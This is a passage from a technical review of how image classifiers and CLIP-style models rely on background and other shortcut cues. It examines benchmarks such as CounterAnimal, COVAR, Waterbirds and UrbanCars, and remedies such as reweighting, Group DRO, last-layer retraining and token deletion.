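| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.9 |

Every CLIP model in the study did worse on the counter group. Larger models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 dropped 20.0 points and ViT-bigG/14 dropped 10.6. More data alone did not reliably help, since ViT-B/16 dropped less when trained on OpenAI's roughly 400 million pairs than on LAION's two billion. Models trained on strictly filtered data, such as DataComp and DFN, tended to have smaller drops, and Wang and colleagues recommend such filtering as a promising remedy.

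These improvements look smaller in the last column. A drop in percentage points tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, even if the background matters as much as before. The drop for ViT-L/14 is 16.0 points with LAION-2B and 10.2 with DFN-2B, but the odds of a correct classification fall by a factor of 2.4 in both cases. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, which corrects for overall accuracy in a different way. Filtering and scale clearly produce models that recognise more animals on unusual backgrounds, but it is less certain that these models rely less on the background.

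Surprisingly, ImageNet-trained networks did better than CLIP models of similar size. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet lost 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture lost between 14.4 and 20.9. Wang and colleagues conclude that web data contain different background cues from those in ImageNet. However, the comparison favours ImageNet networks in two ways. They were trained on labelled examples of these exact classes, while the CLIP models were given only the class names. The backgrounds were also selected using a CLIP model, much as the photographs in ImageNet-A were selected using a ResNet-50, which then did worst on them. The ranking also has exceptions. The CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp lost 9.4 points, while the ImageNet ViT-L/16 lost 11.1.

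### The dispute over the gap

Selecting backgrounds by a model's accuracy makes that model look worse than it is. Groups average about 130 to 160 photographs, so accuracy can differ by five points by chance, and which backgrounds score best and worst is partly luck. Three other CLIP ViT-B/32 models, trained on different data, lost 22 to 24 points instead of 30, so selection probably added several points to the drop for the model used for selection. Wang and colleagues accept that the set leans towards CLIP, as they intended, and they left this model and its training data out of their comparisons of scale. Their main defence is that the drop also appears in CLIP models with other architectures and other training data.

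A drop in accuracy shared by all these models could still come from differences in the animals rather than the backgrounds. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be half covered by branches. The two groups contain photographs of different animals, not the same animals placed on different backgrounds.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each photograph, then covered everything outside the chosen object with grey and enlarged the object. If the background alone caused the gap between common and counter photographs, removing it should close the gap.

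| Model | Gap with background | Gap without background |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | about 10 | about 10 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (DFN-5B) | about 6 | about 6 |

The gap stayed above five points in every model the researchers tested. They conclude that the common photographs may be easier by about 8 to 10 points, and that the background is a factor but perhaps not the main one. Results from the ImageNet networks suggest a similar figure, since the better ones lost 8 to 10 points on photographs that nobody had selected for them.

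The experiment has two weaknesses. To pick the right object, Rubinstein and colleagues used the outline that gave the correct class the highest probability, which requires knowing the label. This probably did not matter much, since a method that did not use the label left a gap of 8.8 points instead of 8.5 in OpenAI's model. A larger worry is that outlines may be worse for animals partly hidden by leaves or rocks. If these animals are more common in the counter group, poor outlines would create part of the remaining gap.

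The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Removing the background cut the 15-point gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 by 6.5 points, so this model relies on backgrounds, but CounterAnimal makes that reliance look more than twice as large as it is. For the two models trained on filtered data, removing the background barely changed the gap. Their remaining gaps are therefore poor evidence of background reliance, and filtering may have reduced that reliance by more than the original figures show.

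### COVAR and the causes of errors

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, also argue that CounterAnimal blames the background for other kinds of error. They examined individual mistakes of a CLIP ViT-B/16 with a method that works as follows:

1. Group the image's patches into a few clusters with similar vectors.
2. Block all attention to the patches of one cluster, in every layer and head, and record how far the similarity between the image and the predicted class name falls.
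3. Repeat this for each cluster and combine the results into a heat map.
4. Compare the map with an automatic outline of the object, and call the error background-driven if the map overlaps more with the background.

This map comes from an intervention, unlike a map of attention weights, because blocked patches cannot pass information to the class token through other patches. A language model (GPT-4o) then judged whether the wrong class looked similar to the right one.

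The model misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the counter photographs. But Agarwal and colleagues labelled a similar share of the errors in each group as background-driven (6.2% and 7.3%). These errors occurred in 2.0% of all common photographs and 3.4% of all counter photographs, so they account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of its errors, the model mistook an animal for a similar one, such as a jaguar for a cheetah.

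These figures may understate the effect of the background, because the map explains only why the predicted class scored high, not why it scored higher than the correct one. If the model mistakes a polar bear on grass for a brown bear, most of the similarity to "brown bear" comes from the animal, even if the model would have been right without the grass. The method would then attribute the error to the similarity between the animals.

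The COVAR dataset, built by Agarwal and colleagues, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then varied the size, viewpoint, position or orientation, which brought the total to 396,000 images. When they meant to change only the background, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by 24 points on average, with no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Yet they labelled only 15.6% of the errors as background-driven. Those errors amount to about 7.5% of all images, which is less than a third of the 24-point drop.

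Either the labels miss many errors that the background caused, or the editing itself caused much of the drop in accuracy. COVAR has no control set like Mixed-Same in ImageNet-9, where cutting and pasting alone lowered accuracy, so we can't tell from its results which explanation is right.

The table shows part of their comparison of 18 models, including SigLIP and its successor, SigLIP 2. SigLIP is a relative of CLIP that scores each image-caption pair separately.

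| Model | Training data | Accuracy, changed background | Errors labelled background-driven | The same, with smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 30.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 30.1% |
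| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, 256 pixels | WebLI | 57.5% | 16.5% | 33.6% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | WebLI | 64.1% | 19.8% | 36.8% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32, 256 pixels | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 45.7% |

Larger models were more accurate, but the share of background-driven errors did not fall with size. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem and that curated training data reduce background reliance, but the evidence for curation is weak. Models trained on DataComp do slightly better than those trained on OpenAI's data for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, but much worse for ViT-B/32 (where the DataComp model also used larger images). The newer SigLIP 2 models aren't consistently better than SigLIP by this measure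 either.

Shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of background-driven errors in most models. A small duck covers fewer pixels, so a model may well rely on the surrounding lake instead. But the heat map of a ViT-B/16 has only 14 by 14 cells, and a map that coarse will overlap less with a small outline regardless of which pixels the model uses. Accuracy, which does not depend on the map, also fell by about half.

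### Errors from the classifier on top

An image encoder can represent a background without the final prediction depending on it. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, examined this last step by splitting CLIP's final class token into components that people can interpret. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

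$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \varepsilon$$

The dictionary had 30,000 directions $\mathbf{v}_i$, of which at most 64 had a nonzero strength $a_i$ for any one image, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Some directions respond to cliparts or to scenes from video games. To estimate how much component $j$ contributes to the similarity $y$ between the image and a prompt, they multiplied its strength by the gradient:

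$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The product approximates how much $y$ would fall if the component were removed. They checked the estimates by deleting components in order of estimated importance, which reduced the similarity faster than the other rankings they tried.

They then looked for images that scored high for a class they did not belong to, and flagged components that contributed far more than they usually do for images that do belong to it. They found more than 220 failure cases, which came from words with two meanings ("crane"), compound names ("Egyptian cat"), writing in the image, or spurious visual cues. The first two kinds arise on the text side, so a better image encoder would not necessarily fix them.

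Dreyer and colleagues also compared written prompts with linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors. The prompts were better at telling real class members from images with only the spurious cue, but worse when words were ambiguous or the image contained writing. A plausible reason is that a linear classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its own training set, whereas a prompt doesn't depend on that set. A prompt can therefore reflect cues learned from web data, but not new ones from a small dataset.

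Researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the image vectors of a medical CLIP model. Two of the most influential components responded to red or pink colouring. Although they together supplied under 8% of the relevance for the non-melanoma class, making the images redder had a large effect on the predictions. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on all other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The colour change may have affected the lesions as well as the surrounding skin, so the background may not account for the whole effect.

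Encoders trained without captions, such as DINOv2, have the same problem. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) studied the final vectors of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 on datasets that include Waterbirds and CounterAnimal. For each biasing concept, they looked for a single direction $v$ such that $v^\top h$ shows whether the concept is present in the image with vector $h$. Some linear methods separated images with the concept from those without it as well as nonlinear classifiers did, so a simple classifier trained on these vectors can easily learn to use the concept. Park and colleagues observed this with frozen networks, including DINOv2, especially when the training textures always matched the labels.

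### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, usually pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two that use CLIP encoders. The models chose from only 20 class names, those most often confused by the CLIP model used for selection.

| Model | Common | Counter | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 48.0% | 39.7% | 8.3 |
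| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.1% | 30.1% | 10.0 |

The drops are smaller than those of most CLIP models, but this doesn't show that the language model corrected the encoder. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 85.4% of the common photographs correctly from 1,000 names, so it is unlikely that a CLIP encoder lost the information that LLaVA needed to choose among 20. Many of LLaVA's errors probably arose later, when the language model interpreted the image features or worded its answer. Such errors can hide a background effect. If a language model spoils half of the correct answers at random, a 20-point drop in the encoder becomes a 10-point drop in the complete system. (Wang and colleagues list CLIP results beside these two for comparison, but the figures are identical to those for 1,000 names.)

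The ranking reverses on ImageNet-D, which contains pictures that a generative model made of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool. Rubinstein and colleagues list accuracies on its background subset of 73.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and 17.6% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. They took LLaVA's figure from an earlier paper, so the two models may not have chosen from the same set of answers. Both multimodal models are also several generations old by 2026, so their scores provide little evidence about current systems.

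To tell whether an error arises in the encoder or later in the system, one can train a simple classifier on the encoder's features, using images with varied backgrounds. The classifier and the complete system are then both tested on the same object against a usual and an unusual background. If the classifier is right on both backgrounds and the complete system is not, the encoder has kept the information needed and the error arises later. If both fail on the unusual background, the encoder is the more likely cause.

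## Why does training favour the background, and does reweighting the examples correct it?

If an encoder represents both the object and the background, training determines how much the prediction depends on each. Standard training initially favours the background, and a model with only two features can explain why.

### The first step in a two-feature model

Let the label $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The core feature is $x_c = cy$ in every image, so it always agrees with the label. The background feature is $x_b = By$ with probability $p$ and $-By$ otherwise. The sizes $c$ and $B$ stand for how strongly the network's features respond to the species and to the scene. A logistic model adds the two features with weights $w_c$ and $w_b$:

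$$s = w_c x_c + w_b x_b, \qquad \ell = \ln(1+e^{-ys})$$

Gradient descent moves each weight $w$ in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = y\,x\,\sigma(-ys)$$

averaged over the images, where $x$ is the feature that $w$ multiplies and $\sigma(-ys)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. At zero weights this probability is 1/2 for every image, so the average pushes are

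$$\text{core: } \frac{c}{2}, \qquad \text{background: } \frac{pB-(1-p)B}{2} = \frac{(2p-1)B}{2}$$

With $p = 0.95$, $B = 1$ and $c = 0.3$, the push is 0.15 on the core weight and 0.45 on the background weight, so the background weight first grows three times as fast. Each weight multiplies its own feature, so after a small first step the background contributes ten times as much to the score as the core feature does, and the model misclassifies every bird on the wrong background. With the same $B$ and $c$, the background would contribute more than the core feature after this step for any $p$ above 0.545.

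In this example, the background feature is larger. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones (simplicity bias), and a lake may be a simpler pattern than a species. But *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that a classifier can rely on the background even when a simple rule based on the core feature would predict every label.

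The formula implies that a network should rely more on the background as $p$ grows. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested this with a pretrained ResNet-18 in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025). They varied the share of mismatched backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set while keeping the number of images fixed, and tested the network on the same birds in front of land and water.

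| Mismatched training images in each class | Accuracy, waterbirds on water | Accuracy, waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 94% | 22% |

Even without any counterexamples, the network got 22% of the waterbirds on land right, so it had learned something about the birds as well.

### What longer training corrects

In the two-feature model, the early preference does not last. Write $k = w_c c$ for the core feature's contribution to the score and $u = w_b B$ for the background's. On majority images the two add up, and on minority images they oppose each other. The background weight stops growing when the pushes from the two kinds of image cancel:

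$$p\,\sigma(-(k+u)) = (1-p)\,\sigma(-(k-u))$$

If the core feature contributed nothing, this would happen at $u = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 2.94 for $p = 0.95$. But every image pushes the core weight $k$ up, and as $k$ keeps growing, the balance point for $u$ falls towards 1.47, half its starting value. Once $k$ passes about 1.8, the core feature outweighs the background, and the model classifies the minority images correctly too.

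The remaining influence of the background fades very slowly. The gradients shrink as the model fits the images better, so $k$ grows only with the logarithm of training time $t$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the background's contribution to the core feature's shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and more slowly when $p$ is larger. Halving such a ratio requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

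To check that this also happens in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with a spurious cue that matched the label and once with a cue that didn't. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new images to fit, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue.

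Reweighting fits what Ghosal and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned a ViT-S/16 on Waterbirds. The model's accuracy on minority examples kept rising long after its average accuracy had levelled off. But reweighting works only if training on the minority images keeps making the network rely more on the bird, and a large network can fit those images without relying on the bird.

### Memorising the exceptions

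Core features are noisy in real images. A bird may be small or half hidden, so a rule based on the bird also makes mistakes in training. A large network can remove these mistakes by memorising individual images from details such as an odd branch or a patch of light. To reach zero training error on Waterbirds, it can either use the background and memorise the 240 images where the background doesn't match the bird, or use the bird and memorise the images where the bird is hard to recognise. If the bird rule fails on 10% of the 4,795 images, the network has to memorise about 480, twice as many as with the background.

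Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, made this argument precise for a linear model with many extra noise features that it can use to memorise images. Among all the solutions with zero training error, training favours the one with the smallest weights. They bound the squared size of the weights for the two kinds of solution:

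$$\|w_{\text{background}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority images, $n$ is the total number of images, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ measures the strength of the noise features, and the $\gamma$ are constants. The norm of the background solution grows only with the number of minority images. The proof requires a majority share of at least 2000/2001, far above the 95% in Waterbirds, so for realistic data the argument relies on experiments.

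Sagawa and colleagues trained logistic models on random combinations of ResNet-18 features from Waterbirds. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model that used 90 combinations and could not fit all its training images. Models large enough to fit them all had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, widening a ResNet-10 raised the worst-group error from 25.6% to more than 60%. In simulated data, larger models did no worse than smaller ones once the researchers removed the spurious feature or made the groups equal in size.

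All these models were trained with reweighting, which multiplies the loss of each image by $1/\hat p_g$, where $\hat p_g$ is its group's share of the training set. On Waterbirds, this makes a waterbird on land count 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Reweighting removes the background's initial advantage, because the weighted data behave as if $p = 0.5$. But once a model can fit every image, the loss weights stop mattering. For a linear model with logistic loss, long training leads to the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, whatever the loss weights.

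However, larger ViTs had higher worst-group accuracy in the comparison by Ghosal and colleagues. They had been pretrained on millions of images, which probably gave them less noisy features for birds and left them fewer images to memorise.

### Three ways to balance the groups

Balanced subsampling discards images at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, under 5% of the training set. Like reweighting, it sets $p$ to 0.5, but it also removes the background rule's advantage in memorisation, because the rule now fails on half of the images. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models then did better on the worst group. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, with almost the same average error.

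Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which the 2019 paper behind Waterbirds introduced, keeps all the images but minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Each group has a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to one. At every step, the algorithm first raises the weights of groups with high loss and then updates the network with the new weights:

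$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\,e^{\eta_q L_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

The step sizes are $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. With $\eta_q = 0.5$, their weights become 0.28 and 0.72. The method shifts weight towards whichever group the network currently fits worst, whereas reweighting fixes the weights in advance. But a network that memorises its training set has almost no loss in any group, so there is no poorly fitted group to upweight. The method helps mainly when strong regularisation, such as a penalty on large network weights, prevents a perfect fit.

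Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), which freezes a network after standard training and replaces only its final linear layer. The new layer is a logistic regression trained on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. The method assumes that the network has learned usable features of the object but that the original final layer combined them badly.

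### Can the last layer separate the bird from the lake?

Le and colleagues tested this assumption on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. In their version of ISIC, coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones, so the researchers pasted patches into malignant test images to create the missing group. All the networks started from ImageNet-1k weights.

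| Network | Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Waterbirds | 46% | 82% |
| ResNet-18 | ISIC | 37% | 71% |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 66% | 86% |
| ViT-B/16 | ISIC | 16% | 76% |

The frozen features therefore contained much more information about the object than the original classifier used. The ViT gained 60 points on ISIC without any change to its features.

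Le and colleagues also asked whether individual neurons in the last layer represent only the spurious feature. For each neuron, they made a Grad-CAM map, kept its brightest region and measured how much of that region lay on the patch or the background. The neuron's spurious score, or s-score, is this share averaged over 50 training images. On ISIC, the s-scores in the ResNet-18 ran from 0 to 0.8, so some neurons responded mostly to the patch. The ViT's average s-scores were low (0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds) and its maps were diffuse, with no clear set of neurons specific to the spurious feature.

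Removing individual neurons helps little even in the ResNet. When Le and colleagues switched off the neurons with s-scores above 0.7, worst-group accuracy on ISIC rose only from 37% to 40%. In another experiment, they removed the connections that the network used for benign lesions with patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions without patches then fell from 57% to 49%, so some of those connections had also helped to recognise cancer.

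A linear layer can still separate the bird from the background when individual neurons respond to both. If one neuron responds to "bird plus lake" and another to "bird minus lake", their sum depends only on the bird. DFR can find such combinations, which would explain why it works on a ViT whose neurons mix the two features.

DFR hardly changed the average s-score, and Le and colleagues conclude that it does not truly remove the spurious correlation. They are right about the frozen features, which still encode the patch, but the s-score is a poor guide to what the prediction depends on. Two classifiers can have very different maps and nearly the same accuracy on the worst group. On ISIC, DFR gave the ResNet-18 a worst-group accuracy of 71% with an average s-score of 0.39, while PruSC, which prunes connections throughout the network, reached 73% with an s-score of 0.18.

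### Two shortcuts at once

Subsampling, Group DRO and DFR all need a group label for each image they balance, and the groups have to reflect the right shortcut. Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, which is labelled. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens when there are two.

The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each car stands in front of an urban or country scene, with an object such as a fireplug or a cow pasted to its right. In training, the scene and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains all eight combinations of car, scene and object equally often.

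The table gives results for a ResNet-50. Ordinary accuracy weights the groups by their shares of the training set. The other columns show how far accuracy falls below ordinary accuracy when the scene, the object or both don't match. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Method | Shortcut labels used | Ordinary accuracy | Drop, wrong scene | Drop, wrong object | Drop, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
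| Standard training | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Scene | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Subsampling | Scene | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
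| DFR | Scene | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

With standard training, the network usually still classifies an image correctly when one cue is wrong, but not when two are. When a method uses labels for only one shortcut, reliance on the other increases in every case. After subsampling by object, for example, a wrong scene lowers accuracy by 60 points instead of 15.

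The composition of the training set may explain this. Group DRO with scene labels gives extra weight to cars in front of the wrong scene, but 95% of those cars still have the matching object beside them, so the model can easily reduce the worst group's loss by relying on the object. Subsampling by scene keeps about 10% of the images, which means discarding about 90% of those that contradict the object cue.

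Labels for both shortcuts help, but subsampling with them keeps only about 1% of the images, and ordinary accuracy falls by more than 26 points. DFR still loses 45 points when both cues are wrong, so reusing frozen features works less well here than on Waterbirds. Some loss of ordinary accuracy is expected, because a spurious feature is useful while the training distribution holds. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off for regression models.

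### Guessing the groups from early mistakes

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that many remedies require prior knowledge of the shortcut. Several methods try to avoid this by inferring the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network briefly, collects the images it gets wrong and gives them more weight when training a second network. This can work because, under the two-feature model, the images a network gets wrong early in training are those on which the background misleads it.

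With two shortcuts, the result depends on when the first network stops. On UrbanCars, after one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the scene on 83% of the validation images and the object on 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Li and colleagues ran JTT and a related method, EIIL, with each stopping point:

| Method | Passes by the first network | Drop, wrong scene | Drop, wrong object |
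|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| JTT | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 |

After one pass, the errors mostly reveal the scene shortcut, and correcting it strengthens the object shortcut. After two passes, the reverse happens.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters naming a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. To test whether models rely on this cue, they made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation image.

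| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Drop with watermark (points) | Gain on the carton class (points) | Rise in average probability of "carton" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 | 7.56 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | 8.7 | 34 | 1.20 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | 6.2 | 34 | 0.82 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | 3.5 | 30 | 0.43 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 76.5% | 4.4 | 12 | 0.01 |

The overall drop in accuracy overstates the effect of the shortcut. In the ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rises by less than 8 points while accuracy falls by almost 27, so many of the new errors probably occur because the watermark covers part of the object. The gain on the carton class is better evidence of the shortcut, since covering part of a carton should not make it easier to recognise. By this measure, the ViTs trained on ImageNet rely on the watermark almost as much as the ResNet-50. CLIP's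 smaller gain may also reflect a shortcut, because Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, the training data of some CLIP models.

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" compares reliance on watermarks, texture and backgrounds on ImageNet, and reports that nearly every remedy increased reliance on at least one of the three. Many of these changes are tiny. For example, if adding a watermark raises accuracy on the carton class by 32 points instead of 30, the difference is one photograph, because the class has only 50 validation images. The paper's results on UrbanCars are much stronger evidence that suppressing one shortcut strengthens another.

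Changes are larger among the pretrained ViTs. SWAG, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, had a background gap of 10.4 points when the researchers trained only a linear classifier on it, and 4.4 points when they fine-tuned the whole network. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet had a gap of 5.4 points.

Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on the same features. One layer is trained on unaltered images, and each of the others on images altered to disrupt one shortcut. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a test image resembles and uses that estimate to weight the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, the accuracy drops shrank to 2.1 points for the scene, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, and ordinary accuracy was 96.7%. On a ViT-B/16 pretrained with MAE, the method reduced the carton gain from 24 to 6 points and the background gap from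 4.5 to 3.7, with almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy. It doesn't need shortcut labels for individual images, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist and how to disrupt each one.

### Finding a shortcut inside a transformer

Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, try to remove that requirement. Their method starts with a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned in the usual way and uses a separate validation set:

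1. Average the final patch tokens of each image, reduce the result to 50 dimensions and sort the images into two clusters.
2. Take the 20 images nearest the centre of each cluster. For every patch in them, average the keys of the 12 heads in the last attention layer.
3. Score each patch by the average distance between its key and the keys of patches in the other cluster, and keep the 200 highest-scoring patches per cluster.
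4. Have a multimodal language model describe these patches and a second language model summarise the descriptions, so that a person can decide which cluster reflects a shortcut. Alternatively, let a formula choose the cluster that is dominated by one class and in which the network is confidently right on that class and confidently wrong on the other.
5. Train a nearest-neighbour classifier to recognise the keys of shortcut patches, and delete the matching tokens from every new image.
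6. Retrain the last layer on the images without those tokens.

The researchers tested the automatic version on three tasks. The shortcuts were coloured bandages beside benign skin lesions, letter markers on X-rays of healthy knees, and the carton watermark. The table gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Skin lesions | Knee X-rays | Cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 51.7% | 37.3% | 69.0% |
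| Balanced subsampling | 52.7% | 47.7% | 80.3% |
| DFR | 59.3% | 41.7% | 80.3% |
| JTT | 66.3% | 40.0% | 72.0% |
| Token deletion only | 61.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Token deletion and retraining | 74.7% | 81.7% | 87.0% |

The full method did best on all three tasks and had the highest average accuracy. It deleted at least one token in 86% to 100% of the images that contained the shortcut, and in at most 8.5% of those that didn't. On the skin lesions it took two minutes on a laptop, compared with 48 for JTT. In a survey, 50 people who saw only the written summaries identified the shortcut 91% of the time, compared with the 51% expected from guessing.

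The comparison puts methods that balance groups at a disadvantage, because only 10 of the 2,000 malignant training images had a bandage, so a balanced subsample contains only 40 images. This may be why DFR gained under 8 points on skin lesions here but 60 in the experiment by Le and colleagues, who also used a different version of the data. The test groups are also small, with about 100 images each, and results varied by up to 9 points between runs. On skin lesions and cartons, more than half of the improvement came from retraining the last layer, not from deleting tokens.

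None of the three shortcuts is background scenery. Kuhn and colleagues write that they left out Waterbirds because ViTs already exceed 90% worst-group accuracy on it. But the supplement to *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* gives 89.3%, a figure from Ghosal and colleagues for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Kuhn and colleagues used ImageNet-1k weights, and Le and colleagues measured about 65% with those. Waterbirds would therefore have been a worthwhile test. A lake that fills most of the picture might be harder to handle than a bandage, because the method would have to delete most of the tokens.

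The method also did not overcome the problem of multiple shortcuts. When Kuhn and colleagues applied it to CelebA, removing one shortcut led the model to use another, with influential patches showing clothing, jewellery and neckties. They describe this without measuring its effect on accuracy. *MiMu* (2025) specifically targets multiple shortcuts in transformers. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, still call shortcut learning a major barrier to reliable deployment. Last Layer Ensemble still has the strongest results on several shortcuts at once, but it requires the shortcuts to be specified.

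## What do background patches do inside a vision transformer?

Deleting the tokens that cover a bandage or a watermark makes sense at the input, where each token describes a single patch. Deeper in the network, attention has mixed the tokens, so a token that started as a patch of lake may contain information about the bird. The prediction may therefore still depend on the object even when the class token draws mostly on background tokens.

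### How information about the bird reaches the lake

Suppose that in one attention layer the lake tokens give 30% of their attention to the duck tokens. In the next layer, the class token gives 90% of its attention to the lake tokens and 10% to the duck tokens. If we ignore the matrices and MLPs that transform the values, information about the duck reaches the class token with a weight of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 through the lake tokens and only 0.10 directly. A map of the class token's attention would be bright over the lake, but it would not show that the lake tokens passed on most of the information about the duck.

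Ghosal and colleagues traced indirect routes of this kind in a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. They used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, to find which patches each of the 576 patches attended to most. In their examples, patches across the image attended most to the beak, claws or feathers, even when a waterbird stood on land. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that background tokens pick up a lot of information about the bird. Rollout gives only a rough estimate, because it treats attention weights as amounts of information.

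Information about the background also spreads to other tokens, as the token swaps by Wang and Lu showed.

### High-norm tokens and registers

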